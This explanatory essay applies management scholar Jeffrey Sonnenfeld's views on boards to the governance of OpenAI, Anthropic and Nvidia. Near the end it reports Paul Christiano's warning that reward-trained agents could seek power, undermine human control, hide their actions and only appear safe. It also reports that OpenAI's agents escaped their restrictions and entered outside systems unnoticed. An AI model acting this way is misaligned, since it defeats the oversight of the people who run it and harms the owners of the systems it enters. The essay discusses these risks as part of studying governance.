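# Jeffrey Sonnenfeld on nonprofit and hybrid governance of AI companies

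## Who Sonnenfeld is and how AI companies have put a mission above profit

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld is a professor of management at Yale University who studies chief executives and the boards that hire and dismiss them. He has spent most of his career on ordinary companies and universities. Two leading artificial intelligence companies have boards that work differently from those of ordinary companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a nonprofit's board still has final authority over its business, an arrangement called nonprofit control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust with no financial stake choose most of its directors. Both companies have a hybrid structure, meaning that they take investors' money but give a body with a social mission power over the company.

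These arrangements are meant to let somebody put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Much then depends on who is appointed, including any safety-focused directors, who are chosen mainly for their concern with, or knowledge of, the risks of AI. Sonnenfeld has made few direct statements about how AI companies organise themselves. He has written about boards in general for more than four decades, but a rule he lays down for a university or a bank is not necessarily his view of OpenAI.

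### Sonnenfeld's career

Sonnenfeld is senior associate dean for leadership studies at the Yale School of Management, and taught earlier at Harvard Business School and Emory University. NACD's *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld*, a short biography from the association that represents American company directors, lists him as a director of the homebuilder Lennar, the stock exchange IEX and the investment fund Connecticut Innovations. He founded and runs the Chief Executive Leadership Institute, a nonprofit that The Conference Board's *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld* describes as the world's first school for sitting chief executives. Company heads talk off the record at its CEO summits, and past guests include Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate backer. Sonnenfeld writes columns for Fortune, TIME, Chief Executive and Corporate Board Member, and his usual audience is executives and board members.

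Leadership succession is Sonnenfeld's oldest subject. His book *The Hero's Farewell* (1988) examined how chief executives leave office. He chaired a commission on CEO succession for the directors' association and served on a national commission on university governance reform, according to the editor's note to *Succeeding at Succession*, his column on how Yale and Harvard chose their presidents. In the column, he praises Yale's board for a nine-month search in which it consulted students and faculty, and faults Harvard's for a hasty and closed one. Sonnenfeld is himself a Yale professor, and the column does not discuss AI. But he offers the Yale search as a model for companies as well as universities, so he clearly thinks some lessons from boards without shareholders apply to boards with them.

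### How OpenAI's structure worked from 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, but a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in.

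OpenAI's nonprofit sat at the top. It had no shareholders, so the sitting directors elected new ones. Below it was the company, a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners invest without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. All the limited partners signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of its principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

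OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor in advance and expected it to fall in later rounds. The potential return was large enough to attract capital, while the cap reserved for the public the enormous profits that might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. But a cap that high has little effect until a company succeeds on a vast scale, so until then OpenAI's investors had the same reasons to want more profit as any other investors.

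The restraint on investors therefore came mostly from voting rules. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including over payouts. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation elect the board and can remove it, but OpenAI's investors had no vote on who the directors were, because they had bought into the partnership and the board belonged to the nonprofit above it. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino how odd it was for the people supplying so much capital to have no voice or control over it.

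Investors also could not insist that the directors protect their returns. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and those it serves. Two lawyers and a governance scholar explained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* that a nonprofit's directors owe this duty to its charitable mission, even when the mission is as vague as benefiting humanity. They also suspected that, until November 2023, several groups around OpenAI had not fully grasped how much authority the nonprofit's board had.

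### Five days in November 2023

At the time, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their announcement, quoted in Fortune (2023), said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities," but gave no details. Nadella learned of the decision a minute before the public did.

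Brockman resigned. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pushed to bring both men back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella offered Altman and Brockman jobs at Microsoft and said anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI could come too. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two. Confino put the workforce at roughly 750, while Good Morning America reported that nearly all 800 employees had signed. Sutskever changed sides and later said he regretted his part.

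On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but employees and Microsoft could put pressure on them without needing a board vote. The employees could leave and take their know-how with them, and many, as TIME noted, held valuable equity in the company. Microsoft controlled much of the computing power.

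WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the firing, attributed it to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, according to a summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security," according to the summary, nor out of worries about the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers had chosen the firm, OpenAI (2023) announced, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Many people had seen the firing as a fight about safety, and they had some reason to. Confino cited a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing technology to market too fast, without considering the risks.

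The lawyers found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers. They also found that it had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond or warning key stakeholders. They concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." There is reason for some caution about the published summary, because it came from a committee of the board that had kept Altman in the job. OpenAI did not release the lawyers' full report with it.

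If the finding is right, the directors in November 2023 were not trying to stop a dangerous product, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens when a nonprofit board does try. It is much better evidence about whether a board with complete legal authority can remove a chief executive whom the staff and the biggest investor want to keep.

### The 2025 conversion

OpenAI's next plan would have ended nonprofit control. In December 2024 it proposed to hand the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science.

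The attorneys general of California and Delaware had standing to object to OpenAI's conversion. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, and it completed the conversion on those terms on 28 October 2025.

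The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the other 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The restructuring removed the profit caps, so everyone now owns ordinary stock whose value can rise without limit. The Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the caps and now has its shares and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

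It is hard to judge whether that was a fair exchange. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant. The group also worried that rewarding the nonprofit for rapid growth would tempt it to favour speed where caution was better. That worry is fair, because the body that can stop a release now gains from a rising share price, which the 2019 directors were not supposed to do.

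The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26 per cent stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and the right to remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, observed that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Investors did gain a power they lacked in 2023. By Not For Private Gain's reading of the corporate documents, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

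The attorneys general attached conditions. The main ones, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), concern safety:

- On safety and security questions the Group's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' returns at all, which is stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires.
- A Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the Group but can attend the Group's board meetings.
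- Most of the Group's directors must be independent of management.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the Group, in the mission or in its own right to appoint directors.

Senior staff must also be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter. The mission-only rule applies to safety and security. On other matters, directors balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering areas such as lobbying.

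The two boards have mostly the same members, which is the arrangement's weak point. At the conversion, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, and OpenAI promised to move one more director to the Foundation alone within a year. The attorneys general recognized the problem, and anyone who serves on both boards must take annual training in the duties owed to each. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart, and argued that if their first loyalty was to the business, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's board would be "effectively meaningless." The Foundation now has eleven directors, among them Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Its formal powers are considerable, but whether it would use them against the company depends on people who also run the company's board.

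Bracy reported in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued to undo the conversion but lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI said in June it had filed confidential papers for a public share offering but had not settled on a date.

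### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021, has been a public benefit corporation from the start and has no nonprofit above it. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trustees elect a majority of the board through a special share, Class T, and can remove those directors. Directors the trust picks still owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024, and the company's legal form gives them "a flexibility, not a mandate" to put the mission first. Anthropic has no rule like OpenAI's that requires directors to ignore profit on questions of safety.

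The trust kept its power when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In late October, four of the trust's five seats were filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Many technology companies issue supervoting shares, which carry many votes each and let founders keep control while owning a minority of the company. Anthropic's seven founders now hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, however many shares the company issues, under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Those matters include the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.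 On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

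## What Sonnenfeld has said about nonprofit control of AI companies

Sonnenfeld has no known published position on nonprofit control of AI companies. A search of the web and news reports found no statement by him on Altman's firing, OpenAI's profit caps or Anthropic's trust, and Fortune's list of his columns from November 2023 to January 2024 includes none about the firing. This is surprising because chief executives' exits are his oldest subject, and by August 2026 Fortune listed more than 180 of his columns. He may well have spoken about OpenAI without the search finding it, since television remarks often leave no searchable text.

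Sonnenfeld's closest published argument is about Nvidia, the chip maker, whose board removed its chief executive in November 2026. Other governance specialists' views of OpenAI's board in 2023 help show how far his argument applies to OpenAI.

### The argument over OpenAI's board

Much of the early criticism was about how the directors removed Altman. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) collected several complaints three days after the firing. The directors had dismissed Altman on a video call without Brockman, their chair, and Evan Epstein of UC Law San Francisco wondered how such a board held its meetings. The board announced the firing on a Friday afternoon, which Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University thought gave employees no time to absorb it. It also surprised OpenAI's biggest investors. Pozner allowed that the board may have made the right decision and then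 undermined its own goals by carrying it out poorly.

Directors of any ordinary company could have made most of these mistakes in a dismissal. The exception is taking investors by surprise. At most private companies, as MacLellan noted, investors would have had seats on the board, so they would have known about it beforehand.

Other critics focused on who the directors were. Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that companies do better with a larger board and a mix of experience. Her examples were handling big partners, employee problems and conflicts of interest, none of which requires knowledge of AI. OpenAI's board had once included Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but both had left by the time of the firing. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 board, but a company can fix the problem by appointing different people.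 OpenAI began doing so within days and left the nonprofit in charge.

Charles Elson, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware, objected to OpenAI's structure itself. "A for-profit and nonprofit don't mix; they have entirely different goals," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to OODA Loop's summary of the report. He wanted the new board to make OpenAI a for-profit company as soon as it reasonably could. Other directors, academics and lawyers in the report also favoured dissolving the nonprofit.

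Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business administration at Georgetown University, disagreed. He told MacLellan that nonprofit control was "sensible" because it suited OpenAI's original strategy, which the company was still following. OpenAI had set out to develop AI responsibly and safely, and a board that answered to investors would have been a strange choice for that. But Schloetzer also suspected that the pressure to make money from the technology and the temptation to abandon the strategy were too strong. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control suggests that he was right to worry, although the attorneys general stopped it.

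Ann Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, went further and defended the firing. In *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional* (2023), she argued that a nonprofit's directors have a special duty to see that it fulfils its mission, so they have cause to act if they believe the chief executive is failing it. She considered caution a worthy goal if OpenAI's mission called for it, even though start-ups do not usually operate that way. The board existed "by design, to remove profit interests from the equation," so on this view the conflict of goals that troubled Elson was the purpose of the arrangement.

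Skeet did not approve of everything the directors did. One of them had published a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI's approach to safety and complimentary about a competitor's. Skeet considered this a conflict of interest that breached the duty of loyalty, and thought the director should have resigned before writing it. She also criticized Altman for trying to start two other companies at the time, because she believed a chief executive should give a company undivided attention.

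Skeet makes a good case that the directors were entitled to put the mission first, but a weaker one that they chose correctly. She acknowledged that outsiders did not yet know how Altman had failed to be straightforward with the board. She also raised the possibility that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence and that the directors feared the consequences. The lawyers who later investigated the firing found that safety concerns had not caused it.

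Skeet also held that directors must manage a nonprofit's assets prudently, and that OpenAI could not do research or release products if most of its staff quit or its funding ran out. Some of the directors, she reported, thought that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That might have been true if the work would have stopped, but Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left, so the same people could have continued the same work without a nonprofit overseeing them. Pozner similarly warned that the board might have endangered its mission by giving up control over the direction of AI.

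None of this shows that Elson's remedy was right. A for-profit OpenAI would have had no conflict between mission and profit because nobody would have had the job of putting the mission first. The firing does show that a nonprofit board needs some way to keep the staff, or at least the technology, when it uses its authority, but Skeet and Schloetzer did not propose one.

### Sonnenfeld's columns on AI

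Sonnenfeld has written a lot about AI, mostly for executives whose companies use it. In June 2023 his Fortune columns covered chief executives' plans for AI and five schools of thought about it. In 2025, judging by Fortune's list of his work, he wrote about AI mainly in terms of leadership and money. In July he doubted that Mark Zuckerberg's spending on AI talent would let Meta catch up with its rivals, and defended Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, against critics of the company's stumbles in AI. In October he and Stephen Henriques, a researcher at his Yale institute, described how an AI bubble might burst.

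In the spring of 2026, Sonnenfeld turned to the control of AI, publishing five columns on the technology with various co-authors between 29 April and 15 May. The column whose title seems most relevant to nonprofit control, *Anthropic's most powerful AI model just exposed a crisis in corporate governance* (2 May), is about the governance of companies that deploy AI. Its full headline includes the phrase "the framework every CEO needs." The column does not assess Anthropic's own board or the trust that elects most of it.

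Companies that deploy AI make different decisions from companies that develop it. If a bank wants to use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions, the bank's directors can decide which accounts the agent may access and who must approve its actions, but not whether the developer releases the underlying model. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have authority over releasing their companies' models, and their decisions affect every customer at once.

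Sonnenfeld's column of 7 May is also about deployment. Its headline presents agentic AI as a "trusted advocate" or a "rebellious Frankenstein", depending on how a company deploys it. This puts a large share of the responsibility on the user. The message is sensible for executives, who can change their own systems but can do very little about Anthropic's. But if a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, careful deployment by most companies will not be enough, because one careless or malicious user can still do harm.

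On 15 May Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote about AI legislation. They complained in the headline that the United States had 1,200 AI bills but "no good test for any of them." A law can bind a developer regardless of its board, and it applies equally whether or not a nonprofit controls the company. Within two weeks, Sonnenfeld had addressed two possible sources of restraint on AI, the companies that use it and the lawmakers who regulate it. His views on a third, a board with a social mission, remain unknown.

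### Nvidia's board and the case against structural remedies

Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the AI industry depends on, is an ordinary shareholder-owned company with a single class of stock. According to *Jensen Huang's return is what Silicon Valley wanted* (Garfinkle, 2026), its board ousted Jensen Huang, who had spent 33 years building the company, in November 2026 over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy.

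Several technology entrepreneurs called for Huang's return. Sonnenfeld opposed it in two columns on 17 November, both written with Henriques and Steven Tian, the research director at his institute. *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) appeared in TIME, and *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (2026), which explained their reasoning about boards, appeared in Fortune. Sonnenfeld had presented Huang's success as a lesson in leadership in June 2025 and held no old grudge against him.

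The Fortune column starts by claiming that no chief executive is indispensable. As evidence, Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques pointed to Nvidia's strong results that day and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had raised the company's forecasts. They thought this proved "once and for all" that Nvidia could flourish without Huang. It doesn't prove that, because the results came out within a week of his ouster and reflect the business as he had run it. It would take years to find out whether Nvidia could do without him.

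Their next premise is that executives who accept other people's money owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders first, ahead of their own enrichment. The three were replying to Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, who had joked that Huang's mistake was to have a board at all. The premise is a strong answer to Durov, but it does not apply to OpenAI in 2023, where the directors' duty was to the mission.

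Sonnenfeld and his co-authors' main claim in the column is that Huang's poor judgement and the "faulty character and faulty process" of the board's oversight were to blame, rather than the board's "clunky bureaucratic mechanics." Bill George, who has written with Sonnenfeld before, also criticized the board two days earlier in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (2026). He believed that the directors were right to act but had until then been negligent about a national security problem.

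The three concluded from this diagnosis that structural remedies would not help. They ridiculed Elson for blaming supervoting shares when Nvidia has none. They also dismissed a proposal by Richard LeBlanc of York University for an independent chair, because Nvidia already had an independent lead director. Their reply to Elson is decisive in Nvidia's case, but their reply to LeBlanc is weaker, since a lead director usually has less authority than a chair. The failure of one company with a sound structure also doesn't prove that structure never matters.

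Elson wanted to end nonprofit control at OpenAI, but Sonnenfeld's quarrel with him was over his views on share classes at Nvidia. The quarrel does not show that Sonnenfeld would keep OpenAI's nonprofit.

Sonnenfeld and his co-authors had written that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, had ruled out Huang's return, but Garfinkle reported that Huang was back eleven days after his ouster. His return does not refute the argument that he should have stayed away, but it gives some support to the idea that structure is not everything. When Altman returned to OpenAI after five days, many people blamed its peculiar board. Nvidia had a conventional board and shareholders with ordinary rights, and its directors could not make a dismissal last either.

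Still, character and structure are hard to separate at an AI company. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law comes close to Sonnenfeld's emphasis when he calls the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Stokel-Walker (2026), who quoted him in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported that the founders helped select the first trustees, whose successors now choose four of the company's seven directors.

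But directors of excellent character can stop the release of a dangerous model only if the company's procedures bring the decision to them. Frazier had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's safety committee can overrule that decision, but only if it chooses to step in.

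Structure also affects the temptations directors face. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that when the same people sit on OpenAI's nonprofit and commercial boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Christiano has now joined Kolter as a director of the nonprofit alone, and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Aprill also said outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. This is a problem for anyone who relies on character and process, because people outside the boardroom can read voting rules in a prospectus but can rarely tell whether directors are asking hard questions.

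## What directors need to know and how a board should work

Sonnenfeld has emphasized character and process over structure since at least 2002, soon after the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. In *What Makes Great Boards Great* (2002), he reported that the boards of the failed companies had followed most of the accepted rules. Their directors attended meetings and owned company stock, and the boards had the usual committees and ethics codes. He concluded that tightening the rules would do little unless boards also changed how their members worked together.

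The article is about ordinary companies, and Harvard Business Review has since reprinted it in *HBR's 10 Must Reads on Boards*. In January 2024, Sonnenfeld applied much the same thinking to a nonprofit in a column on Harvard's governing board. The column came out seven weeks after OpenAI took Altman back but does not mention OpenAI.

### The 2002 article

Sonnenfeld compared the most and least admired companies on Fortune's 2001 list. He examined seven things governance reformers cared about: directors' attendance, shareholdings, skills and age, whether a former chief executive stayed on the board, how many directors were independent of management, and the board's size and committees. None separated the good boards from the bad. Several directors of GE, the most admired company, held less than $100,000 of its stock, while all the directors of the least admired companies held substantial stakes.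 Enron had only two insiders on its board, whereas insiders typically made up half of Microsoft's.

Of Sonnenfeld's findings, those on directors' skills matter most for AI companies. Kmart had six current or recent heads of Fortune 500 companies on its board when it collapsed. Enron's directors included an accounting professor, a former bank chief executive, a hedge fund manager and an economist who had run the federal agency that regulates futures trading. Sonnenfeld thought no company could have had more suitable financial expertise, yet directors claimed that Enron's transactions had confused them. He suspected that the experts' presence had even done some harm, because the other directors deferred to them.

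Sonnenfeld believes the best boards are effective "social systems." Directors who respect one another come to trust one another, so they share bad news. Once they all have the same information, they can challenge each other's conclusions. This cycle often breaks when a chief executive does not trust the board enough to share information with it. Enron's chairman and chief executive, for example, never told the directors that an employee, Sherron Watkins, had raised serious questions about the accounts.

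Sonnenfeld thinks open dissent may be the most important part of the cycle. At the medical device maker Medtronic, one director argued so convincingly against an acquisition that the board abandoned it. He also wants directors to switch roles, so that someone who likes the big picture sometimes has to study the details. He thinks each director should have individual duties, as at Home Depot, where directors had to visit at least eight stores between meetings. He also wants boards to evaluate themselves. In a 2001 survey of 200 chief executives who sat on other companies' boards, 63 per cent said those boards had never had a performance evaluation.

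The evidence for all this is mixed. Fortune's list measures reputation, not the quality of oversight. Sonnenfeld also cites a survey in which 99 per cent of public companies had an audit committee, so comparing those companies cannot show what would happen without one. His good examples, such as UPS and Home Depot, were thriving at the time, and it is easy to find healthy debate on the board of a company that is doing well. He has some support from Kathleen Eisenhardt and L. J. Bourgeois, whose data showed that the highest-performing companies had very contentious boards. He also grants that the reformers' rules had helped companies avoid problems.

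So the rules are probably best seen as a minimum, which fits Sonnenfeld's recent writing on Nvidia. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door to shareholder lawsuits* (2026), he and Tian explained the *Caremark* doctrine of Delaware law, under which directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. The lack of board structures such as a safety committee mattered in two cases. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no system for board oversight of food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the resulting lawsuit settled for $237.5 million.

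Sonnenfeld and Tian concluded that a board must itself monitor any risk that could destroy the company. They asked who at Nvidia had carried out a review that cleared a suspicious customer, and whether the reviewers reported to independent directors or to management. OpenAI's directors could ask the same about the safety tests on a new model. But Sonnenfeld and Tian also said that boards cannot simply trust management even on risks that nobody could foresee. That standard is hard to meet, because directors need some idea of what to look for.

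Sonnenfeld still ranks the board's character first. When Jon Kleinman, interviewing him for the consulting firm Insigniam, asked in effect whether better routines could protect a company from the unknown, Sonnenfeld answered that character matters more. He also wanted directors to get their papers in advance and to feel free to seek opinions outside meetings. He called it "a troubling sign" if management objects to that.

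### Harvard's five failures

Claudine Gay resigned as president of Harvard in January 2024, after six months in the job. In *Harvard's board is guilty of 5 key failures* (2024), Sonnenfeld put most of the blame on the Harvard Corporation, the university's main governing board. His account is one-sided, and much of it concerns Gay's conduct.

He begins with the search that led to Gay's appointment. The student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, called it the "shortest presidential search in history." Sonnenfeld argues that the board overlooked a thin publication record and a lack of faculty support. The search committee had also passed over outstanding scholars because they had less administrative experience. The board asked Gay to resign two weeks after declaring its confidence in her.

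The second failure was a slow response to people worried about antisemitism on campus after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Donors threatened to withhold money. After Gay's testimony to Congress went badly, the board said nothing publicly for a week, and it did not meet with concerned students and alumni. The directors had privately asked Gay to act promptly, but she reportedly delayed until spring. At least two directors began meeting privately with professors and former deans to seek information that the board's lawyers and advisers may have kept from them.

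The board next had to handle plagiarism allegations against Gay, and Sonnenfeld treats its response as a failure of the duty of care. The directors held a hasty review instead of a full independent investigation. A law firm called the allegations "demonstrably false" while Gay was already correcting the passages, and their number grew from two to dozens. The university referred to "a few incidents of inadequate citations." Sonnenfeld considered this a special exemption because Harvard had disciplined students in 42 plagiarism cases the year before.

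Fourth, he complains that the board attacked its critics to protect the president and let Harvard's reputation for integrity suffer. He sees this as a breach of the duty of loyalty, because directors should never put an executive's interests above those of the institution's stakeholders.

Last, the board did not explain itself. Universities usually consult their faculty about who leads them, but Harvard's professors learned little about why the directors had changed their minds, and news of Gay's resignation leaked hours before the announcement. The board did not name the three experts who had reviewed her work or publish their findings. Sonnenfeld thought the silence allowed people to present the resignation as a victory for racial bigotry.

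In a companion piece, *The Bitter Board Lessons of Harvard's Disaster*, he reported that about 87 per cent of 70 university presidents polled at a Yale summit thought it was right for Gay to step down. He advised other boards to commission an independent investigation quickly, admit what is true, and explain how and when they will correct their mistakes. This advice applies whether or not an institution has shareholders, and he addressed it to companies too.

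Sonnenfeld knew about half of Harvard's directors well and admired their expertise and character, but he added that he had "said the same thing about the failed Enron board 22 years ago." His explanation was groupthink, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a group suppress their doubts to keep the peace. Able people can then reach a decision that few of them would have made alone.

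Groupthink is hard to check from outside, especially in a board as secretive as Harvard's, and it is hard to square with the directors who broke ranks to question the faculty. Sonnenfeld's column also still discusses structure. He presents Harvard as a warning to "overly insulated boards which avoid accountability," and quotes William Kirby, a former Harvard dean, who had called the board too remote, too uninformed and "simply too small." Size was one of the features Sonnenfeld had found unimportant in the 2002 article. A nonprofit may well find it easier to insulate its board, since no shareholders can vote the directors out, but Enron's shareholders had that power and it did not protect them.

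### What this means for OpenAI in 2023

Soon after Altman's firing, T. T. Ram Mohan observed in *OpenAI storm* that most commentators blamed OpenAI's mix of nonprofit and for-profit entities. Others wanted directors with different expertise. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023), the board adviser Greg Lau told MacLellan that Taylor and Summers would bring order, but OpenAI needed directors with a deeper background in AI. Patricia Lenkov, an executive recruiter, asked for legal and cybersecurity knowledge and more governance experience.

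Sonnenfeld's examples make both explanations less convincing. Enron was a for-profit company with experienced business people on its board, and Harvard is a nonprofit with a distinguished board, but by his account both boards failed. OpenAI's old board also had business experience. MacLellan identifies D'Angelo as the chief executive of Quora and McCauley as the chief executive of GeoSim Systems. A conventional structure or a few more executives might have helped, but neither would have guaranteed a better decision.

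By Sonnenfeld's criteria, the more serious faults were in the process. If Altman was not candid with the directors, they lacked the shared information they needed for a good debate. They then dismissed him without a full inquiry and gave the public almost no explanation, which resembles Harvard's third and fifth failures. Neither board had properly established the facts before deciding, though Harvard's kept its president too long and OpenAI's moved too fast.

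This assessment applies his criteria, but he has not published one like it. He does mention the firing in a single sentence of *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a 'lack of candor'* (2026), written with Henriques and Tian. That sentence recounts the employees' revolt and does not blame nonprofit control. The column is mainly about Huang's return, which Nvidia's directors approved unanimously before their own investigators had finished, so they too acted without all the facts.

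Private Company Director's *Board Lessons from OpenAI and Harvard* also compared the two nonprofit boards but reached a different conclusion. It suggested that an altruistic mission, rather than the interests of the organisations, seemed to have driven both boards' decisions. That describes OpenAI's board reasonably well, but Sonnenfeld's complaint about Harvard's is nearly the opposite. He thinks it neglected the university's mission in order to protect one person.

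### OpenAI's new directors

OpenAI has since recruited both kinds of expert. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join its board and the Group's. Nubank has more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer and treasurer. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to OpenAI's planned share offering, which could come in 2027.

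Christiano followed in September, joining only the Foundation's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and he later tested advanced models for the US government. The Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee. The committee already had an expert in Kolter, whom OpenAI appointed to the board in August 2024 for his knowledge of AI safety (OpenAI, 2024).

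Sonnenfeld has no known published opinion of these appointments, but his criteria suggest what to look for. As a former chief risk officer, Vince should be good at seeing how people in an institution deceive themselves. He might notice that the people who check for danger report to the people who want to launch, or that management has relaxed a limit just before a deadline. Sonnenfeld described a similar warning sign to Kleinman, in which charts come back at the next meeting with new labels and different benchmarks. Both bankers should also be able to tell when OpenAI's spending commitments have left it unable to afford a delay.

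Their experience would help them much less in judging whether a safety test is any good. Banks can estimate losses on loans from decades of defaults, but there is no comparable record of people losing control of an advanced AI system. Loss of control is the danger that worries Christiano most. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates.

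Christiano explained that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide their actions. A director who knows these training methods can ask whether a model that passed a test is safe or has only learned to look safe. But alignment research is poor preparation for spotting financial pressure in a contract or a budget. Directors with either technical or financial expertise can do little with it if management withholds the evidence.

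Some failures call for both an alignment researcher and a risk officer. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. The alignment researcher is the right person to examine why the agents did it, though the risk officer might be quicker to ask why nobody noticed.

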